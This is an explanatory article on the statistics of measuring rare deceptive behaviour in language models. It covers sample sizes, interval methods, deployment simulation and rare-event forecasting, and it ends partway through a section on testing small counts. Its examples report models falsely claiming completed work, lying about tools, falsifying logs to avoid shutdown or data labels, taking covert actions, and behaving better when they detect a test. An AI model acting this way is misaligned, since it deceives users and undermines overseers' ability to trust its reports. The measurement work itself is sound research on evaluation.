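# Detecting changes in rare deceptive behaviour of AI models: statistical power and test-retest reliability

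## What counts as a change in deceptive behaviour, and why rarity hides it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes give users false accounts of what they have done. For example, a coding assistant may report that all tests passed when it never ran them. The companies that build these models, and the outside groups that test them, measure how often this happens and compare the rate between versions of a model. A rise may mean that training made the model more deceptive. It may also be due to chance, because many current measurements find only a few cases of deception, and a count that small can change by a large proportion even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

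### What evaluators score as deception

Evaluators use a scoring rule to count deceptive responses, even though philosophers have not settled what a lie is. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the GPT-5 models, defines deception as a response to the user that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". The typical cases came from an earlier OpenAI model, o3, which would claim actions it had not taken, say unfinished tasks were complete, or make up past experiences.

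Other rules cover more kinds of behaviour. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, which describes tests that the British evaluation group Apollo Research ran on GPT-5 before its release, counts "covert actions". Examples include sending falsified measurements to an auditor and breaking an explicit promise never to use a forbidden tool.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, a benchmark of 1,532 tasks for AI agents, add a condition about purpose: the false statement or action has to serve the agent's objective. Purpose is hard to observe, so in practice they look for a mismatch between what the agent knew and what it reported. Suppose a tool returns an explicit message that a requested file does not exist, and the agent then tells the user that it has downloaded the file. The agent had the facts in front of it, which makes an honest mistake a poor explanation. Their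 deception rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[J(x_i,\tau_i)=\text{deceptive}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a task, $\tau_i$ is the record of what the model wrote and did, and $J$ is the judge, the model or person who labels that record. The bracket is 1 when the label is "deceptive" and 0 otherwise. Each scored response or run is one sample, and a sample that the judge labels deceptive is an event. The deception rate is the number of events divided by the number of samples.

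A measured deception rate depends on the judge's scoring rule as well as on the model. When Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception for one test, an impossible coding task, GPT-5's rate on that test dropped from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 of Apollo's test environments count equally, this change alone lowered the overall average by about 2.3 percentage points. The average after the change was 2.46%.

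### A doubling that 500 samples can miss

Suppose a developer's coding assistant falsely claims to have completed work in 0.5% of its responses to a fixed set of prompts. This is the base rate, the deception rate before any change. The developer wants to notice if a later checkpoint, meaning a version of the model saved during training or released, reaches 1%. If the product gives a million such responses a day, the rise would mean 5,000 more false claims daily.

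The developer never gets to see the 0.5% directly. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an honest report on one run and a false one on the next. Behind the results lies an underlying rate, the share of events that the developer would find with an unlimited supply of samples. What the developer has is an observed rate, the share in the samples actually drawn. Sampling noise is the gap between the two that comes from the luck of the draw. Its typical size is the standard error, which for a rate $p$ and $n$ independent samples is

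$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 samples per checkpoint, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points at a rate of 0.5% and 0.44 points at 1%. The difference between the two observed rates includes the sampling error of both, so its standard error is about 0.55 points, slightly larger than the 0.5-point change the developer is looking for.

Counts make this easier to picture. The developer should expect 2.5 events from the old checkpoint and 5 from the new one. Nobody observes half an event, of course, and the actual numbers scatter widely: the old checkpoint produces no events at all about one time in twelve. If the samples are independent, the binomial distribution (the one that describes repeated coin tosses) gives the odds for the comparison:

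- In about 77% of comparisons, the new checkpoint shows more events, as it should.
- In about 10%, the two counts are equal.
- In about 13%, the order reverses, and the checkpoint that deceives twice as often looks like the more honest one.

So the developer sees no rise nearly a quarter of the time, even though the rate has doubled. Noise can also produce an apparent rise. If both checkpoints have an underlying rate of 0.5%, the later one still shows at least twice as many events as the earlier one in about 29% of comparisons (counting any increase from zero as a doubling), and a developer who raised the alarm at every apparent doubling would raise a false alarm each time.

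A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to put down to luck. A false alarm occurs when the test reports a change although the underlying rates are equal, and by convention testers often set the rule so that this happens at most 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a stated size. The strict limit on false alarms greatly reduces power here. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, would detect the doubling from 0.5% to 1% in fewer than one comparison in ten. Reaching the usual power of 80% takes several thousand samples per checkpoint.

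Taking more samples improves a measurement's reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements of an unchanged model agree, relative to the real differences among the models compared. Validity is whether the measurement captures deception at all. When OpenAI's researchers sorted flagged responses by type, GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, which was leaving out citations that its instructions required. In many of those cases, there was no relevant source to cite. A developer could therefore measure that category consistently and still learn little about dishonesty.

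### How low the published rates are

Apollo Research reports average covert-action rates of 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5 over its 24 environments, which are staged scenarios with tools, files and a task. It gives neither figure a confidence interval, the usual way to show sampling noise. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the underlying rate in 95% of repetitions. We can still roughly guess the noise from a separate analysis in the same publication, which covers 3,110 GPT-5 samples. With that many independent samples, the standard error on 2.46% would be about 0.3 points. The gap between the models is 2.7 points, so if Apollo sampled o3 about as heavily, chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

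OpenAI measured the same two models by running an automated monitor over their written reasoning in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The two measurements used different prompts and judges, and both found a drop of roughly half, which is better evidence of a real improvement than either figure alone. But the average can fall while deception rises on a particular test. In Apollo's log-falsification test, where a model can misreport readings to keep an organisation from being shut down, o3 reported false values in 0% of runs and GPT-5 in 3%.

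The 2026 figures range from well under 1% to more than half, depending on the model and the test. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated research task and counted the runs in which the model falsified data labels. OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, and counted all serious misconduct, including deception. The system card gives all four counts without intervals. The intervals in the right-hand column below are calculated from those counts, assuming the samples are independent.

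| What OpenAI reports | Model | Events | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels | GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10–0.27% |
| Falsified data labels | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 36% | 27–46% |
| Serious misconduct, all kinds | GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.04–0.09% |
| Serious misconduct, all kinds | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 of 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.11–0.17% |

The difference in the label result, 0.17% against 36%, is so large that 100 runs of the older model were plenty to show it. In the coding result, the newer model had about half the rate of the older one, the same ratio as in the hypothetical developer's case, and the intervals do not overlap. But showing this difference took more than 54,000 tasks per model. With 500 tasks each, the expected counts would have been 0.3 events for the newer model and 0.7 for the older one, and the most likely outcome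 would have been no events from either.

Rarity also depends on how serious a behaviour must be for the evaluator to count it. OpenAI places most overclaiming of success among its milder grades of misconduct, and flags at those grades were common, occurring in 13.6% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and colleagues also found low rates for some models and high rates for others under neutral instructions. Depending on task type, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 1.5% to 2.2% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 9% to 58%. The study's results table has no intervals either.

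Some published comparisons omit the counts. On coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into false reports, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misrepresentation as four times that of GPT-6 Astra, but gives the rates themselves only in a chart. A ratio of four could come from 400 events against 100, which would be decisive, or from 4 against 1, which would be very weak evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's system card of November 2026, relays a headline finding that the two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is a claim about a change in deceptive behaviour, but the headline gives only the direction of the change, not its size. OpenAI does report uncertainty for some other results, printing 95% intervals beside GPT-6 Astra's scores on some tests of resistance to malicious prompts.

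### Where an apparent change can come from

The developer wants to detect a real change in the model's behaviour, but the observed rate can also change for other reasons. Sampling noise is one, and it is the only one that more samples reduce. The evaluator may have altered the prompts, and even a more forceful statement of the model's goal can multiply the rate. Someone may have updated the judge or tightened the scoring rule, as Apollo did. Training also involves chance. Two runs of the same recipe, started from different random numbers, can produce models with different rates, so a gap between two checkpoints need not reflect anything the developer changed on purpose. In a deployed product the users change too, and a month with more impossible requests gives the model more occasions to claim work it has not done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists drift in user traffic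 and in the company's own processing and evaluation pipelines among the weaknesses of its estimates. Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case the measured rate can fall while behaviour in ordinary use stays the same.

### What rests on the comparison

Developers use estimated deception rates to judge whether their own remedies work. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this, then compared its deception rates with o3's to see whether the training had helped. By March 2026, such estimates were also a pre-release check. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took earlier conversations with users, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often the replies were deceptive. OpenAI would have investigated further if the results had been markedly worse in the most safety-relevant categories.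 For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally.

In September 2026 a comparison of this sort reportedly helped stop a release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model, due in October, had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what it had permission to do and in how it "communicates back to the user" about its work. Deception was therefore part of the case against the release, and may not have been enough on its own. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations,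 which the original report did not identify.

Neither account gives a rate or a number of samples, so an outsider cannot tell whether the rise resembled 36% against 0.17% or five events against two and a half. OpenAI would have lost a major launch to a false alarm, while missing a real rise would have put a more deceptive model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

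## Choosing where to look: ordinary traffic or prompts that provoke deception

Before deciding how many samples to take, the developer has to decide which prompts to draw them from. A random sample of ordinary traffic, meaning users' real conversations with the product, estimates how often users encounter deception. Prompts that tend to provoke deception, such as coding tasks with no possible solution, produce many more deceptive responses per thousand samples. This helps because comparisons of rare rates usually have too few such responses.

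Prompts that provoke deception can make a change much easier to detect. OpenAI trained a version of o3 to reason about a written anti-scheming specification before acting, and covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13% of runs to 0.4%. A hundred runs of each version would almost certainly have been enough to show that drop.

Prompts that provoke deception save samples only when the change between checkpoints grows along with the base rate. Suppose such prompts raise the hypothetical coding assistant's rate of false claims from 0.5% to 10%. If the new checkpoint is twice as deceptive everywhere, the rate on these prompts rises from 10% to 20%, and the developer needs about 200 samples per checkpoint for 80% power, compared with several thousand in ordinary traffic. If the new checkpoint instead adds half a percentage point everywhere, the rate on these prompts rises from 10% to 10.5%,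 and the developer needs nearly 58,000 samples per checkpoint, while ordinary traffic would still require only several thousand.

### When a change on one predicts a change on the other

Traffic is a mixture of different kinds of request. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of traffic, and the model deceives at rate $r_k$ on it, the overall rate is

$$R=\sum_k w_k\,r_k$$

Risky kinds of request make up a much larger share of a test set designed to provoke deception than of ordinary traffic. If a new checkpoint deceives more often on every kind of request, the deception rate rises in both, but if it improves on some kinds and gets worse on others, the two rates can move in opposite directions.

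Suppose 1% of requests to an assistant are impossible, and it makes false claims on 20% of those and 0.3% of the rest. Its overall rate is then about 0.5%. The developer then rewards the next checkpoint for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The rate of false claims drops to 10% on those tasks but rises to 0.9% on everything else. A test made up only of impossible tasks would show deception falling by half, even though the overall rate users encounter had roughly doubled to 1%.

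Choosing prompts because earlier models failed on them introduces a further bias. A new model that fails as often overall as its predecessor, but on different prompts, will look better on such a set because the prompts were chosen from the predecessor's failures rather than the new model's. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are chosen this way. They come from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

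The two measures can move in opposite directions between real releases. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports these figures. The study aimed to forecast a model's ordinary-traffic rates before its release.

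### Deployment simulation

The method reuses conversations that people had with the previous model:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and drop whatever followed. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Give each prefix to the candidate model, which writes the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
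4. Fix a judge prompt for each category of misbehaviour and label the replies. The share that the judge labels as misbehaviour is the forecast, and the developer freezes it.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real replies and compare.

Because the prefixes are real, they contain few of the cues by which a model can recognise a staged test. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, though, so it cannot capture how a user and a new model would adapt to each other over several turns. (Simulating more turns did not noticeably help in OpenAI's early experiments.)

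Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded traffic from Codex, the API and business accounts, as well as conversations with file attachments, so the sample omits much of the work a coding assistant does.

For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 categories on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the forecasts were blind to the results, although some of the final versions came after the model's release.

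### How good the forecasts were

The method did best at predicting the direction of change. In 13 cases across three launches, a production rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5 and the challenging prompts covered the same category. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

The margin is less certain than it looks. Three of the six misses on the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model scored zero bad replies, so the prompts could not show whether the rate had risen or fallen. Even prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour can produce too few events. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and deployment simulation was right in all five, but if the methods were equally good, one of them would still be right in all five about one time in sixteen. All 13 cases also concern disallowed content such as hate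 or sexual material, because the challenging prompts have no deception categories. Across all tracked categories, including deception, the simulation got the direction right in 84% of cases with a change that large.

For deception, the GPT-5.4 forecasts can be set beside what the judge found after release. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, in production | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, found |
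|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The top row matches the hypothetical developer's problem, except that the base rate is about half as high. The forecast was within 10% of the actual rate. But the rate had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, so a guess of "no change" would have been closer, and the result doesn't show whether the method would have caught a doubling. Lying about tools is better evidence, because that rate tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

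The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a steep fall from GPT-5.2's level, but the rate tripled, ending up 21 times higher than predicted. The simulation had done well on the same behaviour in a retrospective test, in which the audit in step 3 would have discovered it before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

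Overall, the simulation did not predict better than the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the counts they later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, and the p-value of 0.66 gives no evidence of an advantage. This result depends largely on three categories, because the misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the success on lying about tools. It is also fragile, since the p-value was 0.20 before the team corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had copied as 74 instead of 267.7. The simulation came closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

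To find out where the errors came from, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. The model and the traffic were the same as in production, so any difference between the rates in the regenerated replies and the production rates must come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from this source. The researchers suspect a mismatch between their sampling software and the production version, which they say they have since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

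A factor of 2.5 is still larger than the doubling that the hypothetical developer wants to detect. The developer can do better by running the old and new checkpoints through the same simulator on the same prefixes and taking the ratio of the two simulated rates. Any error that inflates both rates by the same factor then cancels, but a fault in a simulated tool could easily affect only one of the rates if one checkpoint relies on the tool more, and that error would remain.

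Coding agents make this harder, because their next step depends on files, services and networks that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, in tests on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Without the extra material, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also similar to those in real internal use, which matters because a simulation can look real to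 a judge and still give the wrong deception rate.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. It regenerated replies in GPT-5.4 Thinking conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.6 system card gives separate forecasts of misaligned behaviour for ChatGPT and for internal traffic.

### A version for outside evaluators

Researchers outside the company have no access to its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting rates with those in production.

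The predicted rates were loosely right, and 95% of them were off by a factor of about 11 or less. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results provide some signal, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a particular release got worse.

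Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, as expected for a behaviour that depends on what the model privately thought.

WildChat is weakest on the behaviours that matter most for agents. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as closest to agentic use, including false claims of completed work, lying about tools and calculator hacking. They report errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the others. That number is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour in the same post, so I would trust only that the errors are larger, which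 a second measure of error supports. An outside group studying the hypothetical coding assistant would need a public collection of coding sessions, and someone with access to production data would have to validate it.

WildChat also allows a comparison between ordinary and provoking prompts. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to elicit high-stakes misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This may be because a model's general tendency to misbehave appears under both kinds of prompt. Another possible explanation, which Sheahan and Carroll also raise, is that everyday failures such as hallucination and overcompliance drive Petri's overall score. In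 either case, the agreement concerns general misbehaviour across models from different companies and periods, so it may not extend to neighbouring checkpoints that differ only in deception.

### Oversampling risky prompts and reweighting

A developer can combine the two sources by taking extra samples from the risky part of ordinary traffic and then correcting for the oversampling, a method called stratified sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest it for future simulations, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

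Suppose that 5% of the assistant's traffic is risky, with a false-claim rate of 8%, and that the other 95% has a rate of 0.1%. The overall rate is again about 0.5%, so a simple random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain about 10 events. The developer instead samples 1,000 conversations from each group and finds 80 events among the risky conversations and 1 among the rest. The developer then weights each event by its group's share of traffic divided by its group's share of the sample, which is 5%/50% = 0.1 for risky conversations and 95%/50% = 1.9 for the others.

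$$\hat p=\frac{80\times 0.1+1\times 1.9}{2000}=0.495\%$$

The developer now has 81 events instead of 10, but the standard error falls only from about 0.16 percentage points to 0.10, which a little over twice as many plain samples would also have achieved. The gain is limited by the single event in the ordinary group, which counts 19 times as much as a risky one. A second such event would have raised the estimate to 0.59%.

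The method assumes that the developer knows the true shares and that every conversation has some chance of selection. If risky requests grow from 5% to 10% of traffic and the developer keeps the old weights, the estimate will not reflect the resulting rise. If the sorting step discards some conversations, weighting cannot correct for their absence. Sorting also needs a way to spot risk that takes little compute. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. A classifier trained on the old model's failures may put the new model's failures in the wrong group, where few conversations are sampled and each has a large weight. The estimate stays correct on average but becomes much noisier.

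### Sampling from a less honest copy of the model

Reweighting can also work on replies instead of prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and draw replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They then weight each event by the probability that the original would write that reply, divided by the probability that the copy would. This is importance sampling:

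$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

$P(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model writes reply $x_i$, $Q(x_i)$ is the same probability for the altered copy, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. If the original writes one particular false report once in 10,000 replies and the copy writes it once in 10, each event has a weight of $P(x_i)/Q(x_i) = 0.001$. In 500 replies from the copy, the developer would expect 50 events, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's rate. Five hundred replies from the original would most likely contain no events.

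Angell and colleagues make the copy by measuring the average difference in the model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference to its activity as it writes. A copy that writes very differently from the original produces highly uneven weights, so they keep the copy closer to the original, for instance by letting the original take over after the first few words. On harmful requests, and on tests of flattery and hallucination, their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

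The formula is valid only if the copy can produce every reply that the original can. In practice, it is more worrying that the copy may only rarely imitate the way the original tends to deceive. Those replies will then hardly ever turn up, so most estimates will be too low and an occasional one will be enormous. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on small open models that answer in a single turn without separate reasoning. It estimates the rate for one prompt at a time, and rewording a prompt can shift that rate by orders of magnitude, so a developer still needs a representative set of prompts to draw any conclusions about ordinary traffic.

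### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Some failures are so serious that the developer wants to know whether they will happen even once among millions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. For each prompt they estimate the probability $p$ that a reply shows the behaviour, convert it to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores. If $\psi$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$ the theory of extreme values suggests a straight line:

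$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores and extend the line. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by a constant. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 triggers a certain lie 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 triggers it 1% of the time. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the constant is two thirds. Applying it again gives a rate of about 5% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and once more gives 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

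Jones and colleagues used results from 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

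The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which fails when users adapt to the model or find new uses for it. It also assumes that the ten riskiest prompts already lie on the straight part of the curve. With only ten points, one unusual prompt can change the slope of the fitted line, and the resulting error grows the further the line is extended. Jones and colleagues tested the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude, well short of the range needed for a product with billions of requests.

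A forecast that is accurate only to within a factor of ten is far too coarse to reveal a doubling between checkpoints. Jones and colleagues tested a similar use by forecasting which of two prompt-writing models would find the riskier prompt on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100.

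## Working out how many samples a change requires

The hypothetical developer wants to notice a rise in false claims from 0.5% to 1%, and 500 samples per checkpoint were far too few. The number needed depends on the two rates, the limit on false alarms and the power the developer wants. The calculations below assume independent samples and a judge that makes no mistakes. Later sections cover correlated samples and an imperfect judge, both of which raise the number.

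### Deriving the sample size

Call the old rate $p_1$, the new rate $p_2$ and the difference between them $\delta$. If the developer takes $n$ samples from each checkpoint, the observed difference has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

When both checkpoints produce enough events, the observed difference roughly follows a normal distribution centred on the true difference. If the true difference is zero, the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, 5% of the time. The developer therefore flags a change only when the observed difference exceeds that threshold.

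If the true difference is $\delta$, 80% of observed differences land above $\delta-0.84\,\text{SE}$. To get 80% power, the developer needs this point to sit exactly on the alarm line:

$$\delta-0.84\,\text{SE}=1.96\,\text{SE},\quad\text{so}\quad \delta=2.8\,\text{SE}$$

Putting in the standard error and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

For the coding assistant, that is 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.005², or about 4,670 samples per checkpoint.

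Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version of the formula for language models that also covers comparisons on shared questions. A common shortcut, found in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), replaces the square bracket with $2\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a typical rate for the two groups. With $\mu$ = 0.75%, halfway between the developer's two rates, the required sample size changes by only a few samples.

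The developer can reduce the number of samples needed by testing only for a rise. This one-sided test moves the alarm line from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors and lowers the requirement to 3,679 samples per checkpoint. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives both figures for the same pair of rates. The developer must choose the one-sided test before seeing the data, and can't then announce a fall. Stricter standards require more samples. Power of 90% takes about 6,250 per checkpoint, and a false-alarm limit of 1%, which a developer comparing many checkpoints might want, takes about 6,950.

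The table applies the two-sided formula, with 80% power, to other base rates.

| Base rate | Samples per checkpoint to detect a doubling | Samples per checkpoint to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 432 | 1,470 |
| 1% | 2,315 | 7,750 |
| 0.5% | 4,670 | 15,600 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 78,400 |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 785,000 |

### Why events matter more than samples

Each tenfold drop in the base rate raises the sample size about tenfold, so the expected number of events stays nearly the same. At low rates $1-p$ is close to 1 and drops out of the formula. If the new rate is $r$ times the old one, the old checkpoint has to produce about

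$$n\,p_1\approx\frac{7.85\,(1+r)}{(r-1)^2}$$

events, and the new one $r$ times as many. The base rate no longer appears. Detecting a doubling takes about 23 events against 47, whether they turn up in 5,000 samples or in 235,000. A 50% rise takes about 78 against 117, and a 20% rise about 430 against 520. A tripling takes only 8 against 24.

This makes it easy to judge a published comparison by its event counts. OpenAI's comparison used 54,218 coding tasks per model, but its counts of 34 and 73 events would have been too low to show a 20% difference.

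The same thing happens outside deception research. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, compares the problems that a model switched between solving and failing. Its 1,163 problems yielded only 233 to 255 such switches per training method, and the planned comparison needed about 249. A comparison of overall accuracy would have counted every problem, making the effective sample several times larger.

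### Zero events and other small counts

A run with no events still puts an upper limit on the rate. If the underlying rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest plausible rate, which is close to $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 500 samples without an event, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.6%. This result counts against a rate of 1%, which would produce no events in 500 samples less than 1% of the time. It doesn't show that the assistant has improved on a rate of 0.5%, because an assistant still at that rate would produce the same result about one time in twelve. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the developer would need 598 samples without an event, and for 0.1% they would need 2,995.

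The textbook 95% confidence interval fails when there are few or no events. It is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that same rate. With no events, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the assistant never lies. With one or two events, the interval extends below zero.

Three other intervals avoid this. The Clopper-Pearson interval, usually known as the exact interval, keeps every rate under which a count this high, and a count this low, would each have at least a 2.5% chance. The Wilson interval works out the standard error afresh for each candidate rate instead of using the observed one. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian: it starts from a standard weak assumption about the rate, updates it to a beta distribution with parameters $k+\tfrac12$ and $n-k+\tfrac12$ after $k$ events,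 and keeps the middle 95%. For 500 samples they give:

| Events | Textbook interval | Exact | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.74% | 0% to 0.76% | 0% to 0.50% |
| 2 | −0.15% to 0.95% | 0.05% to 1.44% | 0.11% to 1.45% | 0.08% to 1.28% |
| 5 | 0.13% to 1.87% | 0.33% to 2.32% | 0.43% to 2.32% | 0.38% to 2.18% |

(The exact limit for zero events is 0.74% here and 0.6% under the rule of three because the table leaves 2.5% in each tail, while the rule of three leaves all 5% on one side.)

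Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, reached much the same conclusion, favouring Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for small samples and warning that textbook advice about when the standard interval is safe "cannot be trusted".

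The 92.5% is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so it overstates how reliable the textbook interval is for rare deception. At a true rate of 0.5% and 200 samples, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, because 37% of such runs have no events. The "few hundred datapoints" in the full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper is also not a safe threshold for rare behaviour. At a rate of 0.01%, a run of 5,000 samples will usually contain no events, and the interval then collapses to zero width, just as it would with 20 samples.

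### Testing two small counts

There is a simple exact test for comparing two rare counts. Suppose the two checkpoints produced $t$ events between them. If their underlying rates are equal and the developer took the same number of samples from each, every event was equally likely to come from either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the chance that $t$ tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real events did. With unequal samples, the coin is biased in proportion:

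$$P(X_2=k\mid t)=\binom{t}{k}\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^{t-k}$$

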